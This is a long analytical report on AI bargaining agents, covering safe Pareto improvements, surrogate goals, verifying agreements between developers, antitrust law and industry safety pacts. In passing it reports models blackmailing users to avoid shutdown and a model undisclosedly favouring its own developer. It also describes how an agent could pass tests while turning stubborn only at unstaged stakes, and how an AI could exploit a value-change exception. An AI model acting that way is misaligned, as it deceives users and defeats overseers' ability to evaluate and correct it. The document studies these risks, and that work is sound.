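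DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), later explained in more detail why the ability to avoid conflict might not be enough. In his example, two agents, Alice and Bob, can make fully credible conditional commitments and have no private information. Bob could avoid a clash by looking up Alice's program on a server they both trust before he chooses his own. But Alice's program can demand more from anyone who looked first, because someone who looks is probably willing to adjust.

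Suppose they are dividing 100, and Alice's program demands 70 if Bob looks. He then gets 30. If he doesn't look, he gets 50 when their demands fit together and nothing when they clash, so he does better by not looking if he thinks the demands will fit more than 60% of the time. He could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but Alice can write a clause against that as well. (A renegotiation program avoids this trap, because a counterpart that demands more on account of it loses the benefit.)

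A cleverer Bob would see all this more clearly but still face the same choice. DiGiovanni claims only that greater ability does not rule out clashes, not that they are inevitable or that risking one is always rational.

DiGiovanni argues that an agent's past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do next, although some theorems in economics suggest that capable agents would learn each other's habits and so guess correctly. Bob made his earlier decisions when less was at stake, and he has probably revised his beliefs about other agents since, so Alice has no obvious way to extrapolate from those decisions.

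These arguments are a good reason to doubt the 95%, but they don't show how far it should fall. They also apply to the human specialists, who can't predict what Bob will do any better than Alice can. The specialists' advantage is a head start on the theory, and they can pass on much of that theory by writing it down where later systems will read it.

DiGiovanni's other replies to the commenter are harder to answer in this way, because they concern what happens before any very capable system can influence the decisions. Developers might adopt a bad policy and build it into the first such systems. His example is training an agent to make fair demands and refuse unfair ones, with no other protection. Advising against a policy like this takes much less knowledge than choosing the right one, so it is harder to criticize as premature.

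DiGiovanni also pointed out that some commitments take preparation. An agent that wants to promise not to exploit an offer has to make the promise believable, which may require tools that nobody can improvise during a dispute. Developers might instruct aligned agents to be cautious about strange strategic problems and consult people first. He thought this was a sensible minimum, but it only helps if the people know enough to give useful answers.

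### Questions that nobody can check

The expectation that more capable systems will have better answers is most plausible where somebody can check the answers. A dialogue written in 2025 illustrates the difficulty where nobody can. Two copies of an aligned and extremely capable AI are considering a deal with superintelligences in other universes. One estimates a 0.213 probability that such minds make decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind this estimate. The first replies that they have worked in the past, but it is relying on the same principles to judge what counts as working. The copies then turn to their developers' old records and find they would have to decide how to interpret and improve on the views recorded there.

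On this argument, a question deserves early attention if its answer helps define what a catastrophic mistake would be and no result could show that the answer was wrong. Bargaining raises several such questions. An agent that deliberately avoids learning what its opponent has committed to still needs some belief about it, and the evidence it allows itself will not settle which belief is reasonable. An agent using an SPI has to bargain as it would have without one, and somebody has to decide what that means for a system that has never been in that situation.

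People cannot simply hand these questions to the first aligned AIs, because those AIs' initial attitudes will shape the answers. Training can reward an AI for solving problems with checkable solutions and for not harming anyone, but this is little evidence of how it will treat questions whose answers cannot be checked. Its successors may then inherit its attitudes.

Some evidence suggests that current models are not neutral on questions that are difficult to check. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not mention this influence. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens when a developer asks its model which bargaining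 standard is fair. If it does, two developers that each rely on their own model for advice might end up further apart than if they had not asked.

A system that tries to stay flexible can also lock in an assumption by accident. For example, an AI might commit to do whatever the wisest version of its earlier self would have wanted, and define that version as one that reasons with exact probabilities. If the AI later concludes that exact probabilities are often unjustified, its commitment still ties it to them.

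This argument supports a great deal of early work, perhaps too much. The accompanying list of topics includes the nature of time and the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which developers will not settle before releasing their agents. The argument also left open how much anyone should do in advance. It is a more persuasive reason to keep early decisions open to revision than to reach conclusions now.

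### Keeping the option open

The current request to developers takes roughly that form. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR wants to prevent *lock-out*, an early decision that makes a later cooperative arrangement impossible or unattractive. It asks developers only to avoid ruling SPIs out where the burden of doing so is small. They would not have to adopt an SPI or agree on what is fair.

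The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without anybody's help. It thinks this is arguably not overwhelmingly likely, because an AI or a person might make a mistake first, and because it is unclear whether general progress will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. It considers the stakes large enough to justify trying to make the use of SPIs more likely.

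The earlier example shows why that can be reasonable. If $q$ is 10%, waiting is worth 8.73, compared with 7.6 for deciding now. Halving $q$ to 5% raises the value of waiting to about 9.22. Developers should be willing to give up as much as about 0.49 to halve $q$, even though they should not choose an arrangement today.

CLR also acknowledges that even if nobody rules SPIs out, agents might not have them in place before a conflict starts, which is a reason for more urgency. CLR emphasizes this less because asking developers not to close off an option is less controversial than asking them to prioritize SPIs. The modest request partly reflects what CLR thinks developers will accept, so it doesn't show that everything else can wait.

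### How an early decision can close it

In the simplest form of lock-out, an agent cannot carry out an SPI. In CLR's example, developers who have not thought much about surrogate goals strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval, to guard against misalignment. Then a war between AIs wipes out humanity. The surviving AI may still be pursuing its developers' values and facing threats against them. A surrogate goal would deflect those threats without compromising what the AI cares about, but the AI cannot adopt one because no humans are left to approve the change.

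CLR proposes an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot possibly consult people, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons would gain by making people unreachable or by describing the change as a surrogate goal. Developers would need some way to judge whether the conditions held, but they would be unreachable whenever the exception applied.

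An agent can also rule out milder options by making a crude commitment, such as binding a successor to demand 60% and fight if refused.

In the other form of lock-out, every agent could carry out an SPI, but an earlier decision has removed at least one agent's reason to take part. For instance, if Alice has raised her demands because she expects a softened conflict, Bob may prefer to refuse the SPI and leave her facing the real conflict. An agent might also lose the chance of an SPI merely by being second, if it is harder to give others a reason to join once one side has committed.

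The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not yet know all the ways this might happen, which is its main reason for wanting more research now. A later CLR post from 2026, summarised in the center's research list, examines three obstacles that might lead an agent to opt out: the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and disagreement over which SPI to choose. It also asks when each can be blocked. Anyone advising developers to preserve the incentives for SPIs needs to know what those incentives are, and researchers are still working that out.

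CLR hopes to use examples like the ban on value changes to compile a checklist of warning signs that people and AIs could consult before making a commitment. It admits that a checklist may be the wrong tool. Most of the danger might come from commitment races, which a checklist would do little to stop, or from mistakes that people and AIs would avoid if they had heard of SPIs. In the second case, a company could do much of what is needed by including good material on SPIs in its training data.

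### Tests, a pitch and their side effects

In February 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants stressed the need to clarify the concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The April agenda followed this advice.

The tests would look for models that make or recommend commitments incompatible with SPIs, including when a user asks for them. A user might ask a model to write instructions for a negotiating subagent that can never lower its demand, and a model that did so without mentioning any alternative would probably fail. Other tests would check whether models understand what an SPI is, whether they misjudge the other side's incentives, and whether they treat disputed parts of the theory as settled. CLR also wants to know whether a model facing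 a major decision looks into SPIs before committing, if it has the time and tools.

The researchers would begin with ordinary conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and then use more realistic environments, including Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. They would test whether models do better after reading about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). They plan to report clear failures to the companies' safety teams and design remedies with them.

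They would test only for narrow errors because broader training could backfire. A model that has learned to be wary of commitments might put off the ones that would make an SPI work. If one side hesitates while the other binds itself, caution could cause the loss it was meant to prevent. There are also legitimate reasons to refuse an SPI, and a test that counted every refusal as an error would teach models to overlook them.

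CLR is unsure how much the tests will reveal. Clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and, as the sceptic argues, later models may not behave like current ones. CLR still expects to learn from repeating the tests, and it expects concrete examples to help persuade safety teams. If the results disappoint, it will put more effort into its other work.

That work includes a written "pitch" for the technical staff who decide how companies train and deploy their models and what commitments they make. It would explain SPIs without assuming any knowledge of game theory, show failures by frontier models, and suggest inexpensive changes to current practice. CLR says it wants to encourage coordination on preserving the option, not to push for expensive or far-reaching changes to training.

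The remaining work prepares for AI systems that can do the research themselves, so CLR partly accepts the case for waiting. It is building a benchmark to find out which research tasks it can hand over to them, such as spotting where a document confuses two notions of what an agent would have done without an SPI. The difficulty is again checking the results, since an expert can take a long time to find a subtle error in a conceptual argument. CLR is not very worried that a misaligned AI would sabotage this research, because SPIs are meant to benefit every party, including the AI.

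Results so far are preliminary. By the summer of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had published a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs. The report gives no figure for how often they did. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior & reasoning*, a guide for people who might join the work, covers how to run such tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure. CLR said its very limited capacity was holding back progress. Only one of the eight fellows in its summer programme was working on SPIs, and CLR planned a four-week online course in August to bring in more people. It later added its plans for 2027 to its research list, warning that expert feedback could still change the priorities.

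### Surrogate goals may have to come first

Asking developers only to keep SPIs possible avoids much of the objection, because they don't have to choose a fairness rule or bind their agents to today's theory. They can also ignore the option later if better ideas come along. But they have to know which decisions would rule SPIs out, and the option of using surrogate goals may close very early.

The agenda suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment, so that whoever sets the demands already cares about the harmless threat. Other parties may insist on this order before they agree to direct their threats at the harmless target.

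If they do insist, a developer can keep this option open only by giving its agent a surrogate goal early or by avoiding all other bargaining commitments until it has done so. In the earlier example, $q$ would jump to 100% when the agent made its first commitment, at least for this kind of SPI. The objection would then apply in full again, because developers would have to choose a goal for systems they do not yet understand.

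Other parties may require foreknowledge independence, which means that an agent demands no more than if it had known from the start that there would be no safe Pareto improvement. In that case, surrogate goals probably have to come first. If other parties require only participation independence, the order may matter less. Renegotiation can be added later, because a program can wrap around a strategy that an agent has already chosen, if the strategy leaves room for it. However, each side then has to verify what the other would have done, which may be harder than verifying a goal.

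DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* offers a way to limit what developers must decide early. One of its examples of a partial commitment is handing future bargaining decisions to a successor that has a surrogate goal. The developer would fix the goal and leave every demand to be decided later. This is a much smaller decision than choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, and a poor choice should do less harm, because a surrogate goal has almost no effect until somebody makes a threat.

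The decision would still be hard to take back. A surrogate goal protects its owner only if threateners believe it will last. If the developer can easily remove it to correct a mistake, threateners have a reason to aim at the real target instead, which makes the goal less useful. Developers can reduce this problem by first trying surrogate goals in agents that bargain over small sums, where neither a bad goal nor a failed threat does much harm. That would test the mechanism without settling what a far more capable successor should care about.

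Asking developers to preserve options therefore mostly shifts the objection to the question of what order to do things in. Developers can let their successors decide what is fair, but they have to decide the order themselves, and the theory that would guide that decision is unfinished.

### How much time is left

Agents can already strike deals about as profitably as people can. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate with explicit probabilities, in a trading game. People and language models made similar total gains within their own groups. The models made cautious, conceding offers that other models usually accepted, while people made offers that followed norms of fairness and were refused more often. The Bayesian agents gained the most, though others often rejected their aggressive offers. The models' habit of conceding reduces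 the danger for now, but a company that wanted its agents to earn more would have a reason to train them out of it.

Models are much worse at thinking about how to bargain than at bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found, on what it calls anecdotal evidence, that they are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even with a lot of background material. They do help with some tasks and may soon help with many more. If this is right, agents have learned to negotiate before learning which commitments to avoid, and the case for waiting assumes they will learn which to avoid in time.

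AI agents still have few ways to bind themselves that other parties can check. DiGiovanni's model includes some that they might develop: fine-tuning that gives an agent a surrogate goal, interpretability tools that let outsiders verify a commitment, and software that keeps an agent's original demands separate from its offer to renegotiate. Researchers have begun experimenting with surrogate goals in agents built on language models. Developers will probably build much of the rest themselves, so they have some control over how soon agents can make binding commitments. But a developer that sees a rival's agents gaining these abilities may not want to hold back its own.

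## 2023 to 2026: checking such agreements, and what companies have agreed

A developer that restrains its own agents needs a way to tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Torges expected agreements on compatible agents to be mostly self-enforcing, but in games like Chicken a developer can sometimes gain by cheating.

### When cheating pays

In the earlier example, developers agree that a public coin toss decides whose agent goes first. Suppose one developer secretly trains its agent never to back down. If that agent wins the toss, the training makes no difference. If it loses, it goes anyway, the other agent also goes, as the agreement entitles it to, and they collide. The training therefore helps the cheating developer only if the other agent realises in time that its opponent will not stop, and gives way.

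Let $r$ be the probability that the other agent stands firm anyway. With the payoffs of Schelling's truck game (1 for going first, −10 for a collision), the cheating agent expects $(1 - r) - 10r = 1 - 11r$ in a round it should have lost, while backing up as agreed would have cost it 1. Cheating pays if

$$1 - 11r > -1, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad r < \frac{2}{11},$$

or about 18%. If a collision cost 100, cheating would pay only if $r$ were below about 2%.

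The agreement can enforce itself as long as each agent stands firm often enough and the other developers know it. But in a standoff, an agent loses 10 by standing firm and only 1 by backing up. A cautious developer may therefore train its agent to back up, which encourages other developers to cheat.

Smaller breaches need not risk a collision. If an agreement gives each side half the gains on average, one developer might train its agent to take 52%. If shares vary from deal to deal with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 400 deals has a standard error of 1 point, so the extra 2 points would be just about detectable. Shopping agents might make 400 deals in an afternoon, but two agents negotiating to avoid a war may meet only once, so this check wouldn't work for them.

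### Agents that nobody can read

An agent's learned bargaining policy is not written down, so an inspector could not read it and compare it with the agreement. An inspector could at least look for the features of training that Torges wanted developers to share, but these are among a company's most valuable secrets.

Testing the finished agent avoids that problem, but an agent can pass every test and still break the agreement. If an agent behaves as agreed in 1,000 staged crises, and those crises are a fair sample of real ones, evaluators can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). That rate is high if a failure means war. The sample is also unlikely to be fair. A developer could train its agent to turn stubborn only when the stakes are higher than any evaluator could convincingly stage, and the agent would pass all 1,000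 tests. The same could happen by accident if training never covered such stakes.

The agent that evaluators test may also differ from the one that bargains. Customers write instructions for their agents, as in Liang and Xu's negotiations, and some can fine-tune them, which changes the weights. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall it. An agreement between developers can cover the agents they release, but much of what happens to those agents afterwards is beyond the developers' control.

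### What outsiders could check

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, which rivals can read for free. Such a document can record intentions that no test would reveal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Model Spec includes commitments about how the company means to train and deploy its models. But models may not behave as intended, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document. Companies also publish these documents by choice. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, disclosure requirements don't cover most information of this kind. A commenter on *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* wanted OpenAI to promise in writing to keep publishing the full text, arguing that it could otherwise start keeping the real version secret without breaking any commitment.

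Companies can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, each using its internal evaluations. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that these tests covered only models already on the market. This is a serious gap for bargaining, because an agent may already have made commitments by the time a rival can test it.

Tests already exist for one relevant behaviour, making threats. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall that their earlier experiments found models from across the industry that would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Anthropic then traced the behaviour to science fiction in the training data and taught the model the reasons for behaving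 well as well as the rules. Such tests can therefore lead a company to change its model's behaviour, but they only show whether a model will make a threat. An agreement would also have to cover how the model responds to threats it receives.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies bargaining more directly. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, gives self-interested language-model agents a bargaining task and lets them write their own contracts, some formal and some in ordinary language. It measures how much the contracts improve cooperation, particularly when the parties' positions are unequal. If several companies ran the benchmark and published the results, each could at least see whether the others' agents keep their contracts.

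Torges suggested a tournament between companies' agents. This would be the most direct test of compatibility, because it would reveal clashes with unfamiliar agents that a company cannot find by testing on its own. But the stakes would be small, and a company could enter a milder agent than the one it sells. The results would also show each company which standard favours it, and Torges was counting on companies not knowing this.

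An evaluator inside the company could see more than any of these tests reveal. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported. These evaluators could compare the rewards and the trainers' instructions with an agreement. They would also learn how far the company's agent will go before it concedes. Rivals would most like to know this, so the evaluators would have to limit their reports to whether the company was complying. The published plans do not include bargaining among the things these evaluators are asked to examine.

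### What research on AI treaties offers

Researchers on international AI agreements have worked on verification for longer, but mostly to find out how much computing power a country is using and for what. One common approach, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes, is to set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and to track the chips that could exceed it. This suits a ban on training very large models, but retraining a finished agent to hold out longer in bargaining takes only a tiny fraction of that computing power and would fall far below any such threshold.

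*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more relevant because it considers rules on models, data and code, and identifies more than 20 ways of checking compliance with them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method that lets the operator of a computing cluster prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared workloads. This provides raw evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether the declared workloads complied with the rules. For a bargaining agreement, that decision is nearly all of the difficulty, because an auditor may know when a company fine-tuned its agent without knowing what the agent learned.

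None of these verification methods is ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checks built into hardware as feasible in principle, though some are more developed than others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal methods were not yet technically possible, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often be used instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that research on verification could also teach people how to evade it.

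In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is poorly suited to traditional arms control because its civilian and military uses are so often the same that checking one means intruding on the secrets of the other. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable from outside.

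A separate bargaining module would apply the same idea to negotiation. Some processors can sign a statement of which code they are running, a technique called *attestation*. Two companies could route their agents' most dangerous negotiations through a small program that both had read, and each could check the other's signed statement before their agents negotiate. This would come closest to the readable programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues assumed in their theorem on renegotiation.

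Attestation shows that the agreed program ran, but not that its inputs were truthful. The program would rely on the main model to report what the owner wants and what would happen without a deal, and the model could distort both, as the agents in Clifton's noisy game of Chicken could. The owner might also ignore the result. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point about commitment devices in general, which help only if people use them and cannot bypass them.

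One way to reduce this problem is to promise visible acts, such as payments. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) extend their earlier token games with commitments to transfer money. In randomly generated games, these commitments make safe Pareto improvements possible much more often. They assume that the parties can bind themselves jointly, so someone still has to enforce the payment, though a missing payment is much easier to spot than a change of disposition.

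Whether monitoring is worthwhile depends on its cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. The agreement can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If the same condition applies to developers, the one that gains least sets the limit on what monitoring can cost. Suppose a conflict between their agents would cost each developer 1,000. A developer that estimates the yearly chance of conflict at 1% gains 10 a year by preventing it, while one that estimates it at 0.1% gains 1. Monitoring that costs each of them 5 a year is worthwhile only for the first.

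In Gan's model, the time available to respond to cheating also shrinks, because computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner. An agreement on bargaining would leave little time to respond from the start, since retraining an existing agent is much quicker than building a new frontier model.

### The law on agreements between competitors

Vaynman and Volpe call their proposed club an "AI cartel", a serious term in competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that under the *per se* rule, courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide markets as automatically illegal, whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice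 Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue. Private parties bring most of the cases, so a company cannot rely on the goodwill of the administration in office to avoid a lawsuit.

A common bargaining policy can come close to price fixing. Schelling's house is worth $12,000 to the seller and $20,000 to the buyer. If developers agree that their agents will always split the difference, the price is $16,000. If they agree that a seller's agent will hold out for 60% of the gain, it is $16,800. If thousands of competing sellers use these agents, the developers have in effect written a pricing formula for the whole market. The developers do not sell houses themselves, but they do compete over whose agent negotiates best, and a promise not to offer a tougher one restricts that competition.

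Rules on shared pricing software add to the legal risk for AI developers that agree on how their agents bargain. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement in restraint of trade, and it also covers software that influences other commercial terms. European Union law bans agreements between firms that fix prices "or any other trading conditions". Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. In 2024, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on when they would accept collaboration between competitors.

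An agreement limited to threats and destructive conflict would probably be safer, because each agent could still demand what it likes and the agreement would not set anybody's price. Developers could also argue that agents from different companies cannot deal with each other without some common rules. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in a 1984 case about college football, declining to apply the *per se* rule because teams have to agree on matters such as the size of the field before they can compete. Felstead adds that the rule of reason also applies to organisations that develop standards, so a standards body might be the natural place for such an agreement.

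However, the developers would have to define "destructive" carefully. Threatening to take one's business elsewhere is ordinary competition, and an agreement never to do so would harm customers. A price war hurts the sellers but benefits their customers. If two sellers' agents replaced a price war with something milder, both sellers would be better off. The change could count as a safe Pareto improvement, which is defined only by its effects on the parties to the bargain, but it would also be collusion. A safer agreement would cover only threats of sabotage, cyberattack, blackmail or violence, most of which are already illegal. It would add little to what the law forbids, but it could give companies shared tests for such threats and a shared fallback when negotiations fail.

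Antitrust risk also depends on how an agreement is structured. Felstead compares several ways companies might pause development after a dangerous finding. A company that pauses voluntarily raises little concern, and companies that pause because a law requires it break no antitrust rule. A contract between companies to pause carries considerable risk. The risk falls in between if each company signs up separately with the same outside auditor, because one company's failed evaluation would still stop another's work. Conditional commitments on bargaining also make one company's restraint depend on another's, although they restrict conflict rather than output.

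An article in Lawfare says that fear of a lawsuit may be enough to stop companies from trying, and suggests that Congress could protect safety work as it already protects the sharing of information about cyber threats. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported that lawyers had warned that coordination among the large laboratories might count as restricting output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to consider an exemption, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, thought none was necessary. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a narrow exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but it would not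 cover a common policy on how agents make demands.

### What companies have agreed with each other

No agreement that AI companies had made public by December 2026 commits them to a common way for their agents to make demands, respond to threats or bind themselves. The companies have agreed on other things, and a few of those agreements could later be extended to cover bargaining.

The oldest arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum funds safety research, and its members have shared information voluntarily under an arrangement from March 2025. In April 2026, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using it to share information about rivals that copy their models by training on the outputs. The Forum shows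 that competitors will cooperate when they all gain from it, but it has no rules on how their agents treat each other.

A more ambitious body is in preparation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later put its launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest account of its planned work, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.

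Bargaining is not on that list, but SAFA closely resembles the forum Torges wanted, where developers could settle several issues together. If companies ever made public promises about threats, SAFA could check them. Its main weakness for this purpose is its membership. The planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, and compatibility is only useful among agents that meet. InfoCom also reports a different worry from Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere. He argues that the leading laboratories could protect their lead by writing strict standards for everybody else.

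Commitments to slow development go further in principle. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators, common safety standards and international coordination on the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics called this informal agreement a cartel, and that the companies were still releasing models in early October.

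The episode partly answers Grace (2026), who asked in April in *An easy coordination problem?* why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge risk, could not simply agree to a pause and work out how to police it. They agreed in public within days to let evaluators in, but they did not agree on how much to slow down. An agreement on threats would require less of them than a pause, since it would not delay any products, but it would be harder than admitting evaluators, which each company can do alone.

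The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers each company's own conduct. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes it as a voluntary, industry-led safeguard in *United States*, a survey of American rules, and notes that the binding proposals in Congress had not yet become law. The accord does not cover how one company's agents should treat another's, though an auditor appointed under it could in theory examine that.

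Government rules would avoid the antitrust problem, and Australia has gone some way towards them. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). A parliamentary committee then recommended that evaluators have "employee-like access" (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026). These plans are not yet law, and they concern security and misaligned behaviour. Companies would probably have to report an agent that carried out a threat by breaking into a computer system, but not one that merely refused every reasonable offer.

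Agents from different companies also need common technical protocols to deal with each other. Google published two in 2025. The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents describe what they can do and exchange messages and tasks, and the Agent Payments Protocol lets a merchant confirm that a buyer's agent has permission to pay. Neither protocol restricts the terms agents can propose, so agents can use them to make unfair demands.

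The payments protocol lets a user sign an instruction that sets conditions such as a price limit, and the agent carries proof of it. If the seller can see the limit, the agent is like Schelling's representative whose instructions visibly cannot change. Such protocols may therefore let ordinary agents make credible commitments before anyone has agreed what agents should commit to.

### What companies tell their own models

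The rules that companies publish for their own models come closest to governing bargaining. In the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask it to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. They also list a few things that Claude must never do, whatever the argument, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. This list works as a commitment not to yield on these points, even to a threat. The constitution does not choose between rival ideas of a fair division, and it sets no common rule with other companies' agents for what should happen when a negotiation fails.

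OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of a similar document, the Model Spec. Much of it concerns which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. It also publicly commits OpenAI to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. An agent under that rule should bargain for its user and not for OpenAI, but the rule does not limit how hard the agent may push the other side.

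Either company could add a passage on bargaining without asking anyone. The passage might tell its models not to threaten harm beyond walking away, and not to give a subagent a demand it can never revise unless the subagent also has a milder fallback. If each company wrote its version independently, there would be no agreement for the Sherman Act to prohibit, and anyone could compare the texts. The companies might then find that their models already answer threats in much the same way, or that the difference is small enough to settle through a standards body.
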